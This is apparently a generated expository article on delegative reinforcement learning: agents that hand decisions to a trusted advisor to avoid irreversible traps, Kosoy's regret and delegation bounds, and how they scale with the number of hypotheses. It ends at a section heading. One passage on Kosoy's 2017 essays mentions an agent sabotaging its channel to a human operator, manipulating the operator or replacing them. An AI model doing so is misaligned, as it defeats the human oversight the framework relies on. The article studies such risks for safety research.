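# Can safety guarantees for agents that defer to an advisor extend beyond small finite hypothesis sets?

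## Traps, advisors and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents, which are programs that act in an environment and try to collect as much numerical reward as they can. An agent usually starts out not knowing how its environment works and learns by acting. Theorists prove guarantees about such agents, most often an upper limit on how much reward an agent misses out on while it learns. Nearly all of these guarantees assume that the agent can recover from any mistake.

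A smaller body of work drops that assumption and gives the agent a trusted advisor, typically a human, who can act in its place when it is unsure. The hope is that the agent can then avoid irreversible mistakes and still learn to act well alone. The best-known positive result, by the learning theorist Vanessa Kosoy, covers an agent that chooses among a finite list of hypotheses about its world, and the guarantee weakens as the list gets longer. Realistic agents would need infinite lists, and it is far less clear how much of the guarantee carries over to them.

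### Two buttons

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a small example to show why an agent needs help. The example can be pictured as a panel with two buttons, A and B. The agent receives a reward of 1 on every step as long as it presses A. If it ever presses B, the reward is 0 from then on, whatever it presses. A second panel is identical except that A and B are swapped, and the agent does not know which panel it has.

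Pressing A first ruins one panel and pressing B first ruins the other. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the agent presses A first with probability p, it ruins one panel with probability p and the other with probability 1−p, and at least one of these is a half or more. Over T steps, an intact panel gives a reward of T, while a panel ruined on the first press gives only the 1 that the agent collects before the press takes effect. So on at least one of the two panels, the agent loses at least (T−1)/2 on average, which is about half the maximum reward. A ruined panel is a trap, meaning a state from which the agent can never recover the long-term value it has lost.

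The agent has only two candidates to tell apart, and a single press identifies the right one with certainty, but a wrong press also switches the panel off forever. If the wrong button switched the panel off for only one step, the agent would lose at most one unit of reward by finding out, however long it ran. With a million candidate panels of this second kind, learning would take longer but would still succeed. Learning fails in the original example because a wrong press can't be undone, and the size of the class plays no part.

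In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy applied the same example to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment. Those environments include both panels, so no bound on lost reward can hold across all of them. Kosoy also points out that once irreversible steps are possible, even approximating the best plan given one's beliefs is NP-hard, including when there are only a few fully deterministic candidate environments. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which most computer scientists expect no efficient general method.

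### Resets, forgiving scores and advisors

Theorists usually assume the problem of traps away. Some suppose that every state is reachable from every other, which rules out traps by definition. Others work with episodes and return the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. A less obvious approach is to score the agent against the best policy available from its current state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally useless, so under this scoring it counts as a success on every remaining step.

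Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked out the consequences of that kind of scoring. They studied agents whose performance is certain to approach the best achievable from their current position, in any computable environment. To guarantee this, an agent has to keep trying everything. They proved that, if no course of action in the true environment gives near-maximal reward forever, every event one can describe will either happen or pass permanently out of the agent's reach. Since the agent's destruction is one such event, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated, with probability 1.

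This matters little for a program that plays board games but a great deal in the cases Kosoy has in mind, such as controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery. In those cases, repeated fatal errors during training are unacceptable, and a simulator may leave out a detail that turns out to be decisive. Plaut and colleagues observe that a robotic car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

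The remaining option is to give the agent knowledge it did not gain by experiment. Designers can sometimes write that knowledge down, as a list of forbidden actions or a policy they know to be safe. Kosoy argues that an agent needs some knowledge of this kind, and that people already have it for any task a person can do, but that much of it is intuitive and hard to formalise. An advisor can supply it when the agent asks. On each step, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the advisor, in which case it sees both the advisor's choice and the result.

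This is enough on the two-button panel. The agent delegates its first press, and the advisor presses A. If the agent may assume that the advisor never enters a trap, A must be the safe button, and the agent can press it unaided from then on. The agent could not have learned this safely by experimenting. The inference depends entirely on the assumption about the advisor, since watching someone press buttons at random would be no better than pressing them at random oneself.

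### The vocabulary, on the same panel

An environment is the rules that determine what follows each action. In this example, environments differ only in which button is fatal. A state is the agent's situation, which here is either a live panel or a dead panel. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may depend on everything the agent has seen so far. "Always press A" and "delegate once, then copy the advisor" are both policies.

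Many of the results use a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. A reward n steps ahead is weighted by γⁿ, and multiplying the total by 1−γ keeps every score between 0 and 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps.

Regret is the shortfall of the agent's score against a stated benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is the best policy, which scores 1, and γ = 0.99. An agent that kills the panel with its first press scores 0.01, so its regret is 0.99. On the forgiving panel, where the wrong button loses only a single step's reward, the same mistake produces a regret of 0.0099. As γ approaches 1 and the agent cares about an ever longer future, regret approaches 1 on the fatal panel and 0 on the forgiving one. An agent can then be said to learn its environment if its regret vanishes as the horizon grows.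 Some papers instead add up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps T and require total regret to grow more slowly than T, which is nearly the same requirement.

A hypothesis is a complete account of how the environment behaves and, in Kosoy's setting, how the advisor behaves too. One hypothesis here is that A is safe and the advisor presses A, and the other is its mirror image. These two form the agent's hypothesis class, whose size N is 2. The agent's prior is its belief before it observes anything, say fifty-fifty, and its posterior is its belief after updating on what it has observed. Under the mirror-image hypothesis, the advisor has no chance of pressing A, so seeing the advisor press A once moves the whole posterior onto the hypothesis that A is safe.

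That calculation can fail if the truth is outside the hypothesis class. Suppose that on the real panel, A is safe for the first hundred presses and fatal on the next. Both hypotheses are then false, but after one delegation the agent is certain of one of them. Because it is certain, it presses A for the hundred-and-first time without asking the advisor. Realizability rules out this failure by assuming that the truth is in the class.

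It is a strong assumption. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who wrote the lay guide *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, thinks that complex real environments cannot satisfy it, because a true account of the world would have to include the computer the agent runs on. Kosoy makes a similar argument in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, that an agent can only work with hypotheses it has enough computing power to simulate, and there is no reason to expect the actual world to be among them.

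### Low regret, low risk and few questions

Published guarantees in this area promise different things, and the differences are easy to miss because the word "regret" covers several of them.

The most common guarantee is that average regret goes to zero. An agent that loses 1,000 units of reward over a million steps, and 10,000 over a hundred million, satisfies it. Whether this protects against traps depends on how regret is measured. If the benchmark policy starts from the agent's current state, a destroyed panel adds no regret, so the guarantee gives no protection against traps. If the benchmark policy has its own undamaged panel, as in Kosoy's definition, an early trap adds a lot of regret, so an agent with low regret must be unlikely to fall into one. Late traps add little regret even under this definition. An agent that is certain to destroy its panel 1,000 steps before the end of a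 million-step run loses only the reward from those steps, a thousandth of the total, so its average regret can still go to zero even though catastrophe is certain.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore aims to limit the total chance of catastrophe. In its model, the payoff on each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through the whole run. Regret is the advisor's product minus the agent's, and the goal is for it to fall to zero as the number of steps T grows. A low average risk per step is not enough, because a controller with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin on each of 10,000 steps survives the whole run with a probability of about 0.00005.

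The total risk can shrink as the run gets longer, even though risk only accumulates from step to step. The agent knows T in advance, so it is more careful from the start when it faces a longer run.

A guarantee can also limit how often the agent asks for help. An agent that delegates on every step is exactly as safe as its advisor, but it can't replace the advisor. Theorists therefore ask that the number of delegations grow more slowly than time, so that the total may keep rising but the agent asks less and less often. Limiting questions has a practical benefit too, since a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale, as Plaut (2025) notes in *Learning When Not to Learn*, which studies agents that simply abstain from acting when an input seems unfamiliar. A limit on questions isn't enough by itself, because an agent that never asks meets it. Plaut and colleagues treat regret and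 the number of queries as separate objectives, on the grounds that nobody knows how to weigh one against the other.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives another kind of safety guarantee. It pairs a bound on regret against the best of the agent's mentors with a theorem that the agent's own optimising policy will not trigger any given simple event until a mentor has triggered it. Once a mentor has triggered a harmful event, the theorem no longer rules out the agent's policy doing the same.

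### Measured against whom?

A guarantee's benchmark matters as much as its form. Kosoy compares the agent with the optimal policy, while Plaut's group compares it with the advisor, who may be far from optimal.

Suppose the panel has a third button, C, which is harmless and pays 0.5. A is the safe button that pays 1, and the advisor presses C nine times in ten and A the rest of the time, earning 0.55 a step on average. An agent that does equally well has no regret against the advisor, but it loses an average of 0.45 a step against the optimal policy, indefinitely. Kosoy's benchmark requires the agent to end up pressing A. The agent can achieve this only because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and takes an optimal action with at least some minimum probability. The agent learns that A is safe from the advisor's occasional presses, and can work out for itself that A pays better.

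On safety, however, Kosoy's guarantee is stronger. If the advisor would bring the panel through a long run only nine times in ten, an agent that also survives nine times in ten has zero regret by the measure that Plaut, Zhu and Russell use. Their kind of guarantee requires less of the advisor, but it lets the agent fail as often as the advisor would. Kosoy's rules out such advisors by assumption, and that assumption is harder to check.

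### What could stand in for N

Kosoy's 2019 theorem bounds both regret against the optimal policy and the number of delegations, in environments that may contain traps. The bound grows as a power of the number of hypotheses, as Kosoy had already noted for an earlier version of the result in the essay *Entropic Regret I*. For most classes of interest, that number is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. For example, if button A pays out with an unknown probability between 0 and 1, the agent already faces a continuum of hypotheses, even though they differ only in that one number. Plaut and colleagues regard a finite set of possible environments as unrealistic for many real applications.

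The number of hypotheses is a crude measure of how much an agent has to learn. In *Entropic Regret I*, Kosoy proposes two finer ones: the entropy of the prior, which measures how uncertain the agent is at the start, and a dimension, which measures how long a sequence of observations can continue with each one undetermined by those before it. The essay's theorems apply only where there are no traps. Byrnes's guide quotes Kosoy as saying that the advisor bound can also be generalised to scale with a suitable dimension of the hypothesis space.

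Safety may not carry over automatically to infinite classes. Measures that stay small for such classes generally do so by treating nearly identical hypotheses as one. Suppose A never kills on one panel but kills once in a million presses on another. The predictions for any single press are almost the same, and over a hundred presses it hardly matters which hypothesis is true. Over ten million presses, however, the second panel is almost certainly dead. The problem is therefore to find a quantity that can replace N in the bound and to determine whether the safety guarantee still holds with that replacement.

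## The guarantee for a finite list of hypotheses

Kosoy proved the finite guarantee for a setting called delegative reinforcement learning. In each of infinitely many rounds, the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor. The environment is a finite Markov decision process (MDP), meaning that it has finitely many states and actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a fixed reward between 0 and 1. The agent knows these rewards from the start, but not where its actions lead or how the advisor behaves.

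### What the advisor must be like

Kosoy's definition of a good advisor rests on a definition of a safe action. A state's limiting score is the highest score any policy could earn from there, in the limit as the effective horizon grows without bound. An action is safe if no other action in that state leaves a higher limiting score. On the forgiving panel, pressing the wrong button is safe because it wastes only a single step, and one lost reward doesn't change the limiting score. An action that permanently lowered the attainable reward from 1 to 0.9 would be unsafe, even though few people would call that a catastrophe. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of permanent loss would also be unsafe if the agent had a risk-free alternative.

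An advisor is ε-sane, for a number ε between 0 and 1, if it meets two conditions in every state:

- it takes only safe actions;
- there is a long-term optimal action that it takes with probability greater than ε.

"Long-term optimal" means optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

On the three-button panel, the advisor who pressed C for a reward of 0.5 nine times in ten, and A for a reward of 1 otherwise, is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. Where no action can do lasting harm, even an advisor who picks at random among |A| actions is ε-sane for any ε below 1/|A|. Kosoy uses the random advisor to show that the agent can't just delegate forever. If only one of ten harmless buttons gives a reward, an agent that always delegates to a random advisor gets, on average, a tenth of the best policy's reward.

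An advisor who is mediocre almost all the time can meet the definition, but only if they have no chance of taking an unsafe action in any state. Human advisors may well fail that requirement.

### What a hypothesis contains

Each hypothesis pairs a transition rule, which gives the probability of every next state, with an advisor policy, which gives the probability of every action the advisor might take. Kosoy requires each advisor policy to be ε-sane for the transition rule it is paired with. So if the advisor might press button A under some hypothesis, A is safe under that hypothesis. The reverse doesn't follow, since an advisor may habitually avoid a harmless button.

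The theorem assumes that the true pair is on the list. N counts pairs, so uncertainty about the advisor makes the list longer. If an agent considers ten possible worlds and, for each, ten ways a sane advisor might behave, then N = 100.

### The algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The agent starts with equal belief in all N hypotheses and repeats the following steps.

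1. Draw a hypothesis, and adopt a long-term optimal policy for it for the next T steps.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If there is a surviving hypothesis under which the advisor would never take it, delegate instead.
3. Update all beliefs on the new state and, after a delegation, on the advisor's choice as well.
4. Drop any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below the threshold η.

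If the agent drops the hypothesis it is following before the T steps are over, then for the remaining steps it takes any action that passes the check in step 2 and delegates when none does.

Suppose the agent faces the three-button panel with two hypotheses. Under the first, which is true, A gives a reward of 1 and B is fatal. The second swaps the effects of A and B. Under both, the advisor presses C with probability 0.9 and the best button with probability 0.1. If the agent draws the first hypothesis, its policy is to press A, but the advisor would never press A under the second, so the agent delegates. If it draws the second, its policy is to press B, but the advisor would never press B under the first, so it also delegates.

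The advisor then presses C nine times in ten. That press is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the agent learns nothing from it. Eventually the advisor presses A, which is impossible under the rival hypothesis, and from then on the agent presses A without asking. This takes ten delegations on average. In nine of them the advisor presses C and the agent loses half a unit of reward, for a total loss of about 4.5 units. If the advisor took the best action only once in a hundred steps, the agent would wait ten times as long, which is why ε appears in the bounds.

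In this example, one observation eliminates the rival. Usually, evidence only makes a false hypothesis less and less probable. Without the threshold η, one far-fetched hypothesis could keep the agent delegating for as long as it had any probability. Dropping unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take what Kosoy calls calculated risks.

The danger is that the agent may drop the true hypothesis from its list. While that hypothesis remains, every action the agent takes without delegating is safe, because the check in step 2 covers every hypothesis on the list. Kosoy shows that the probability of ever dropping the true hypothesis, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most η(N−1). This bound applies to the entire infinite run, so the algorithm offers some protection against late traps, which a bound on discounted regret alone would hardly provide.

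### The theorem and its corollary

Theorem 1 in Kosoy's paper concerns the agent's regret averaged over the N hypotheses, each taken in turn as the truth. For some constant C, that average is at most

C · [ ηN + t/T + √((1−γ) · T · ln N / η) + ((1−γ) · T · ln N / η²) · (1/ε + |A|) ].

Roughly, the terms cover, in order, the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, the loss from ending each stretch of T steps in a poor state, the loss from following a wrong hypothesis, and the loss from delegating.

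An agent loses at most about t units of undiscounted reward from a recoverable error. Formally, t is the fastest rate at which the best attainable score from any state changes with the discount factor. The theorem uses the average of t over the hypotheses. On the forgiving panel, t is 1.

Kosoy also bounds t in terms of how quickly the optimal policy settles into its long-run pattern. Suppose the distance from that pattern after n steps is at most F·λⁿ, and the longest cycle in the pattern takes P steps. Then t is at most F(1+λ)/(1−λ) + P. For example, with F = 1, λ = 0.9 and P = 1, t is at most 20. The number of states does not appear in the theorem, although the optimal policy may well settle slowly in a large environment, making t large. Kosoy expected that one could also derive bounds in terms of the numbers of states and actions, but left this to later work.

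The designer can set η and T freely. A high η makes the agent more likely to drop the truth, while a low η makes it delegate more. Longer stretches of T steps mean fewer poor endings but more time spent on a wrong hypothesis. Kosoy balances these effects by letting η shrink in proportion to (1−γ)^(1/4) and letting T grow in proportion to (1−γ)^(−1/4). The result is Corollary 1, which covers every hypothesis on the list individually. Whichever one is true, the agent's regret is at most

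C · Ξ · (1−γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1))^(1/4).

A second inequality limits the number of delegations. The probability that the agent delegates more than K times, over the whole endless run, is at most

C · [ Ξ · (1−γ)^(1/4) + (1/K) · (N⁶ · (ln N)³ · (1/ε + |A|)³ / (1−γ))^(1/4) ].

If the horizon becomes 16 times longer, the regret bound halves and the second term allows only twice as many delegations. The agent therefore delegates a smaller fraction of its decisions as the horizon grows.

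Both inequalities hold only if the horizon is long enough. The discount factor must be high enough for the long-term optimal policies to be truly optimal, and 1−γ must be at most ((t+1)³ / (N² · ln N)) · min(ε, 1/|A|). The second condition is mild. With N = 100, ε = 0.1, five actions and t = 9, it requires a horizon of at least about 460 steps.

### How long a horizon the bound needs

Regret never exceeds 1, so the corollary is informative only when C·Ξ·(1−γ)^(1/4) is below 1. Kosoy proves that a suitable C exists without giving its value, so the table gives the effective horizon needed to bring the regret bound down to 0.1·C, for ε = 0.1, five actions and t = 9. It also lists the values of η and T that Kosoy's formulas give at that horizon. The last column gives a number of delegations that the agent exceeds with probability at most 0.2·C.

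| N | Effective horizon (steps) | η | T | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7×10⁷ | 0.025 | 200 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 3.5×10¹² | 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.1 million |
| 100 | 6.9×10¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 10,000 | 12 billion |
| 1,000 | 1.0×10²⁵ | 0.0000001 | 100,000 | 18 trillion |

An agent that takes one step per second would need a horizon of about 110,000 years for ten hypotheses. For a hundred, it would need about 220 billion years, or about 16 times the age of the universe. The required horizon becomes two million times longer because N⁶ grows by a factor of a million and the logarithm doubles.

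The other quantities matter much less than the length of the list. Doubling the list multiplies the horizon by at least 64. If the advisor took an optimal action one time in a hundred instead of one time in ten, 1/ε + |A| would rise from 15 to 105 and the horizon would become seven times longer.

Six million questions is a lot for a human advisor, but over a horizon of 3.5 trillion steps it averages about one question every 560,000 steps. With a hundred hypotheses, the average is about one every 560 million. The advisor should expect much of the work near the beginning, because an agent has the most reason to ask when it knows little about its environment.

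The horizons in the table come from an upper bound that may be loose, so they are better evidence about the proof than about how long a real agent would take to learn. Kosoy's paper contains no lower bound showing that any agent needs this long. In the three-button example, the agent loses about 4.5 units of reward in total, which is a regret of about 0.0045 at an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. The corollary's bound at the same horizon is roughly C, and it falls to 0.1·C only at a horizon of several million steps. The example is easy, since a single press of A settles the matter, but it shows that the bound can be far above what the algorithm actually loses.

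In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, an early version of their paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) object that Kosoy's bound describes how regret depends on the discount factor, and doesn't imply that the average regret per step goes to zero over time. They are right, because the bound is a fixed number for a fixed γ, and an agent that has discarded the true hypothesis may go on losing reward forever. To get a smaller bound, the designer has to start again with a higher γ, because η and T depend on γ.

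But the practical difference is smaller than it sounds. Plaut and colleagues rely on an algorithm for avoiding catastrophe that also needs to know the length of the run in advance, and its guarantee also improves only from one run to a longer one. If we treat Kosoy's effective horizon as the length of a run, the undiscounted regret grows as the three-quarter power of the horizon. This is slower than the horizon itself grows, so it meets the usual standard for learning.

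Plaut and colleagues have another objection that is harder to answer. Kosoy's agent has to compute an exact posterior over its hypotheses, which is intractable without strong assumptions. With ten hypotheses, the agent does ten multiplications and a rescaling on each step, and also has to find an optimal policy for each hypothesis. It can't work through an infinite class one hypothesis at a time. Even if a better measure replaced N in the bound, the agent would still need a way to carry out the check in step 2 over infinitely many hypotheses.

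### The versions of 2017

Kosoy reached this theorem through two essays from 2017. In the earlier one, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can't see rewards and doesn't know the reward function. It has to infer both what is worth doing and what is dangerous from the advisor's choices. The environments need not be MDPs, and the list of hypotheses can be countably infinite, meaning that one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.

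In exchange, the essay assumes a much better advisor. The advisor is a soft maximiser, which can take any action but is more likely to take better ones, and a number β measures how strongly it favours them. Because such an advisor can fall into a trap, Kosoy requires β to grow faster than H^(2/3), where H is the effective horizon.

A reader explains in a comment below the essay where the two-thirds comes from. Suppose the agent delegates whenever it expects to lose more than H^(−1/x)/β by acting alone, for some number x. Over about H steps, its own choices then lose at most about H^(1−1/x)/β. It delegates at most about H^(2/x) times, and each delegation to the imperfect advisor loses about 1/β, for a total of about H^(2/x)/β. Raising x reduces the loss from delegation and increases the loss from acting alone. The two bounds match at x = 3, where each is about H^(2/3)/β. This bound approaches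 zero only if β grows faster than H^(2/3), so when the horizon goes from a thousand steps to a million, the advisor's β has to become more than a hundred times larger.

The requirement can be milder than this suggests, because β applies to long-term value, and a single step contributes only a tiny part of that. Kosoy notes that if the reward depends only on the latest action and observation, an advisor who favours higher immediate rewards with a constant strength exceeds the minimum. Even so, Kosoy called the assumption unrealistically strong.

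The essay also assumes that the advisor in some sense knows the true environment, and Kosoy argues that some form of this assumption is necessary. Without it, the agent could face the two-button panel again with an advisor who knows no more than it does. Kosoy proved a weaker result for an advisor who has beliefs about the environment but isn't certain of them. The agent eventually does about as well as the best possible plan given the advisor's beliefs, provided that it correctly regards those beliefs as well calibrated.

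Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, made the rewards visible and restricted the environments to those with an underlying finite MDP. This permitted a much weaker assumption about the advisor, which only had to avoid unsafe actions and have some minimum chance of taking a nearly optimal one. The 2019 paper is slightly stricter because it requires a minimum chance of taking an action that is exactly optimal in the long term.

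Under the weaker assumption that the advisor is merely sane, undiscounted regret grows as H^(3/4), compared with H^(2/3) in the earlier essay. At a horizon of 10¹² steps, ignoring constants, that means losing 10⁹ units of reward instead of 10⁸. The regret bound already had the form (1−γ)^(1/4), but its dependence on N was hidden in an unspecified constant until the 2019 paper made it explicit.

Both essays consider the possibility that the advisor becomes unreliable, which the 2019 theorem leaves out. In the first essay, the agent might sabotage its channel to a human operator, manipulate the operator, or find somebody else in the operator's place. In the second, Kosoy divides states into corrupt and uncorrupt ones, and both the advisor and the reward signal become unreliable in the corrupt states. The regret bound still holds if the advisor's actions never lead from an uncorrupt state to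 a corrupt one, and if the agent can always stay in uncorrupt states with almost no loss. Kosoy added that these conditions were still unrealistic for human advisors. They also make the model unsuitable for an AI whose purpose is to prevent catastrophes, since the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe.

The result in the second essay allows for traps. One commenter, Michael Cohen, suspected that it applied only where every state is reachable from every other, which would rule them out, because a line in a proof discards unreachable states. But that line discards only states that are unreachable from the starting point. A dead panel is reachable from a live one, so the proof keeps it, even though nothing leads back to the live panel.

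The second essay, like the first, extends its guarantee to countably infinite lists. For every hypothesis on such a list, the agent's regret goes to zero as the horizon grows. This is because the agent can learn any finite part of the list, so with a longer horizon it can consider a longer initial part. This argument gives no rate of convergence, because the agent ignores a hypothesis far down the list until the horizon is long enough to include it.

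Under the 2019 corollary, this could be very slow. If ε and t stay the same across the list, the factor N⁶ means that a list ten times as long needs a horizon about a million times as long to keep the same bound. Countable lists also leave out many simple classes, such as the continuum of panels that differ only in how often button A pays out.

### Trial runs instead of an advisor

In their 2025 survey of earlier work, Plaut and colleagues knew of only one other paper that had used outside help to bound regret on reward. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) also studies MDPs that contain traps. Its learner specifies a policy and requests a roll-out, which is a trial run that provides information about the transitions the policy produces. No advisor chooses actions for the learner.

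In a large class of such environments, a quantity called active regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps T, and the number of trial transitions the learner requests grows only as the logarithm of T. For a million steps, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14, though both are multiplied by constants. In experiments on small grid worlds, the algorithm did better than R-Max and UCRL, two standard algorithms that lack this kind of help.

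This approach requires a way to try out a policy without the learner suffering the consequences, but it doesn't require anyone who knows which actions are safe. If the trial runs take place in a simulator, the guarantee depends on how accurate the simulator is.

The regret bound also depends on a parameter γ*, which is unrelated to the discount factor. Plaut and colleagues describe it as a rough measure of how bad an action can be, and note that in the worst case it makes the bound grow in proportion to T, which is no better than the regret of a learner that falls into a trap on its first step. Kosoy's bound avoids this problem because t measures only recoverable errors, not the harm from a fatal action. It relies instead on the assumption that the advisor never takes an unsafe action.

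## Information gained per question, and where the hypothesis count enters

Kosoy bounds the number of delegations by dividing the agent's initial uncertainty by the average amount of it that one question removes. The method comes from bandit theory, where the bounds it gives depend only weakly on the number of hypotheses, N. In Kosoy's theorem, however, N appears to the sixth power, and almost none of that dependence comes from the initial uncertainty.

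### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of an agent's belief measures how uncertain the agent is about which hypothesis is true. It is the sum of −p·ln p over all the hypotheses, where p is the probability the agent gives each one, and it is measured in nats. Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and reaches its maximum, ln N, when the agent considers all N hypotheses equally likely. This maximum grows slowly with N, from 3.9 nats for fifty hypotheses to 13.8 for a million.

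The mutual information between the truth and an observation is the average amount by which the observation lowers the entropy. These amounts add up over successive observations, and the entropy can't fall below 0. An agent that starts with ln N nats of uncertainty therefore can't expect to gain more than ln N nats in total, however long it runs.

On the three-button panel with two equally likely hypotheses, the agent starts with ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of uncertainty. With probability 0.1, a delegation leads the advisor to press the best button, which reveals the true hypothesis. Otherwise the agent learns nothing. Each delegation therefore yields 0.0693 nats of information on average, so the agent needs an average of 0.693/0.0693 = 10 delegations, the same figure as before.

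### The information ratio

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, used this accounting to bound the regret of posterior sampling in bandit problems. In a bandit problem, the agent picks an action on each step and receives a random reward. The problem has no states, so no action affects later steps and there are no traps. Their information ratio, Γ, is the square of the expected regret on a step divided by the information the step yields about which action is best. If Γ is small, the agent can lose a lot of reward on a step only if it also learns a lot.

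The square arises because it takes about 1/δ² observations to tell apart two average rewards that differ by δ. Each observation therefore provides about δ² nats of information.

A bound on total regret follows in three steps. Suppose the ratio never exceeds Γ.

1. By definition, the expected regret on a step that yields I nats is at most √(Γ·I).
2. A sum of n square roots is at most the square root of n times the sum of the numbers under them (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Over n steps, total regret is therefore at most √(Γ·n·total information).
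3. The total information is at most the initial entropy of the best action, H. Total regret is therefore at most √(Γ·H·n).

Russo and Van Roy bounded Γ for several kinds of problem. In an ordinary bandit with |A| actions, where trying one action may reveal nothing about the others, Γ is at most |A|/2. In a linear bandit, each action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its d known features. The unknown weights are the same for all actions, so trying any action helps to reveal them, and Γ is at most d/2. With full information, the agent sees after each step the reward every action would have given, and Γ is at most 1/2. For 1,000 equally plausible actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and 10,000 steps, these bounds limit total regret to about 5,880 in the ordinary case, 590 in the linear case with ten features, and 190 with full information.

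H is the entropy of the best action, which can be far smaller than the entropy of the hypothesis. If button C gives a reward of 0.5 and button A gives a reward with an unknown probability, there is a continuum of hypotheses, but the best action is either A or C, so H is at most ln 2. An infinite hypothesis class is not an obstacle when there are few actions and no traps.

### Two accounts of the same ln N nats

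Kosoy applies this method once to rewards and once to delegations. In both cases, the information is about the complete hypothesis, including its description of the advisor, and the initial entropy is ln N.

To analyze rewards, Kosoy treats each stretch of T steps like one round of a bandit in which the agent draws a hypothesis instead of choosing an action. If the agent would collect the same rewards whichever hypothesis were true, following the wrong one loses nothing. Otherwise, the rewards give information about which hypothesis is true. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below η. Kosoy proves that the information gained in a stretch is at least 2η times the square of the expected shortfall, measured against an agent that had drawn the true hypothesis. The information ratio is therefore at most 1/(2η).

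The agent starts with a belief of 1/N in each hypothesis, so η must be below 1/N or the agent would drop every hypothesis at once. So 1/(2η) is more than N/2, the ratio for an ordinary bandit with N actions. In other words, the proof treats the hypotheses as if following one revealed nothing about the others.

That treatment can be very pessimistic. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), which studies a posterior-sampling agent for online retail, applies the bandit bound by treating each hypothesis's best plan as a separate action. The bound allows regret of about 660,000 over 500 selling seasons. In its numerical experiments, regret averaged 109 and did not grow with the number of hypotheses.

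The second account starts from the agent's reasons for delegating. Usually the agent has drawn a hypothesis under which the advisor takes the intended action with probability above ε, but under another surviving hypothesis the advisor never takes it. The advisor's choice is therefore evidence for one over the other. Each holds at least η of the agent's belief, since the agent has dropped every hypothesis below that level. Less often, the agent has dropped the hypothesis it was following and no action passes the safety check. Any action the advisor then takes contradicts hypotheses that together hold at least η of the belief.

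Kosoy shows that in both cases the agent gains, on average, at least

η · ln(1 + ε(1−ε)^(1/ε−1)) nats.

The proof uses a group of hypotheses with at least η of the belief between them. Learning that one of them was true would change the forecast of the advisor's behaviour. Either an action with probability above qε would become impossible, or the probability of the intended action would rise from at most qε to more than ε. Kosoy chooses q so that both changes carry the same amount of information, and that amount is the logarithm in the formula. When ε is small, the whole expression is close to 0.37·η·ε.

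With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, each delegation yields at least 0.00038 nats of information. With fifty hypotheses, the agent starts with 3.91 nats of uncertainty, so it delegates at most about 10,300 times on average. A delegation on the three-button panel yields about 180 times that minimum, because the two hypotheses that disagree each hold half the belief. A delegation yields little when the disagreement comes from a hypothesis the agent already considers unlikely, because ruling it out barely changes what the agent believes.

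### The price of a low threshold

So far, the number of hypotheses, N, has affected the limit on questions only through ln N. Going from 50 hypotheses to 100 raises the initial entropy by 18%, and raises the limit by the same proportion if η stays at 0.01.

But η can't stay the same, because the agent may drop the true hypothesis. Each time the agent drops a hypothesis, the chance that it was the true one is at most η, and the agent can drop at most N−1 before only one is left. This gives Kosoy's limit of η(N−1) on the average risk, which is 0.49 in the example with fifty hypotheses. The agent asks at most about 10,300 questions there, but the theorem allows an almost even chance that it drops the true hypothesis, after which it may enter a trap without asking.

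To bring the limit down to 1%, the designer has to lower η to about 0.0002, which raises the maximum average number of questions to about 504,000. Doubling the list to 100 hypotheses at the same 1% risk raises that maximum to 1.2 million, about 2.4 times as many. The extra entropy accounts for a factor of 1.18, and the lower threshold accounts for a factor of about 2.

The information accounting also requires the agent's beliefs to be a true posterior, which they no longer are once the agent has dropped hypotheses that are merely unlikely. Kosoy solves this by imagining a second environment with an extra signal that reveals the true hypothesis if the agent's belief in it ever falls below η. In this imaginary environment, the agent never discards the true hypothesis, dropping a hypothesis is a valid update on the signal's absence, and every action the agent takes on its own is safe. Kosoy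 proves the regret bound there, then adds the probability that the real and imaginary environments behave differently, which is the risk of discarding the true hypothesis.

### How N reaches the sixth power

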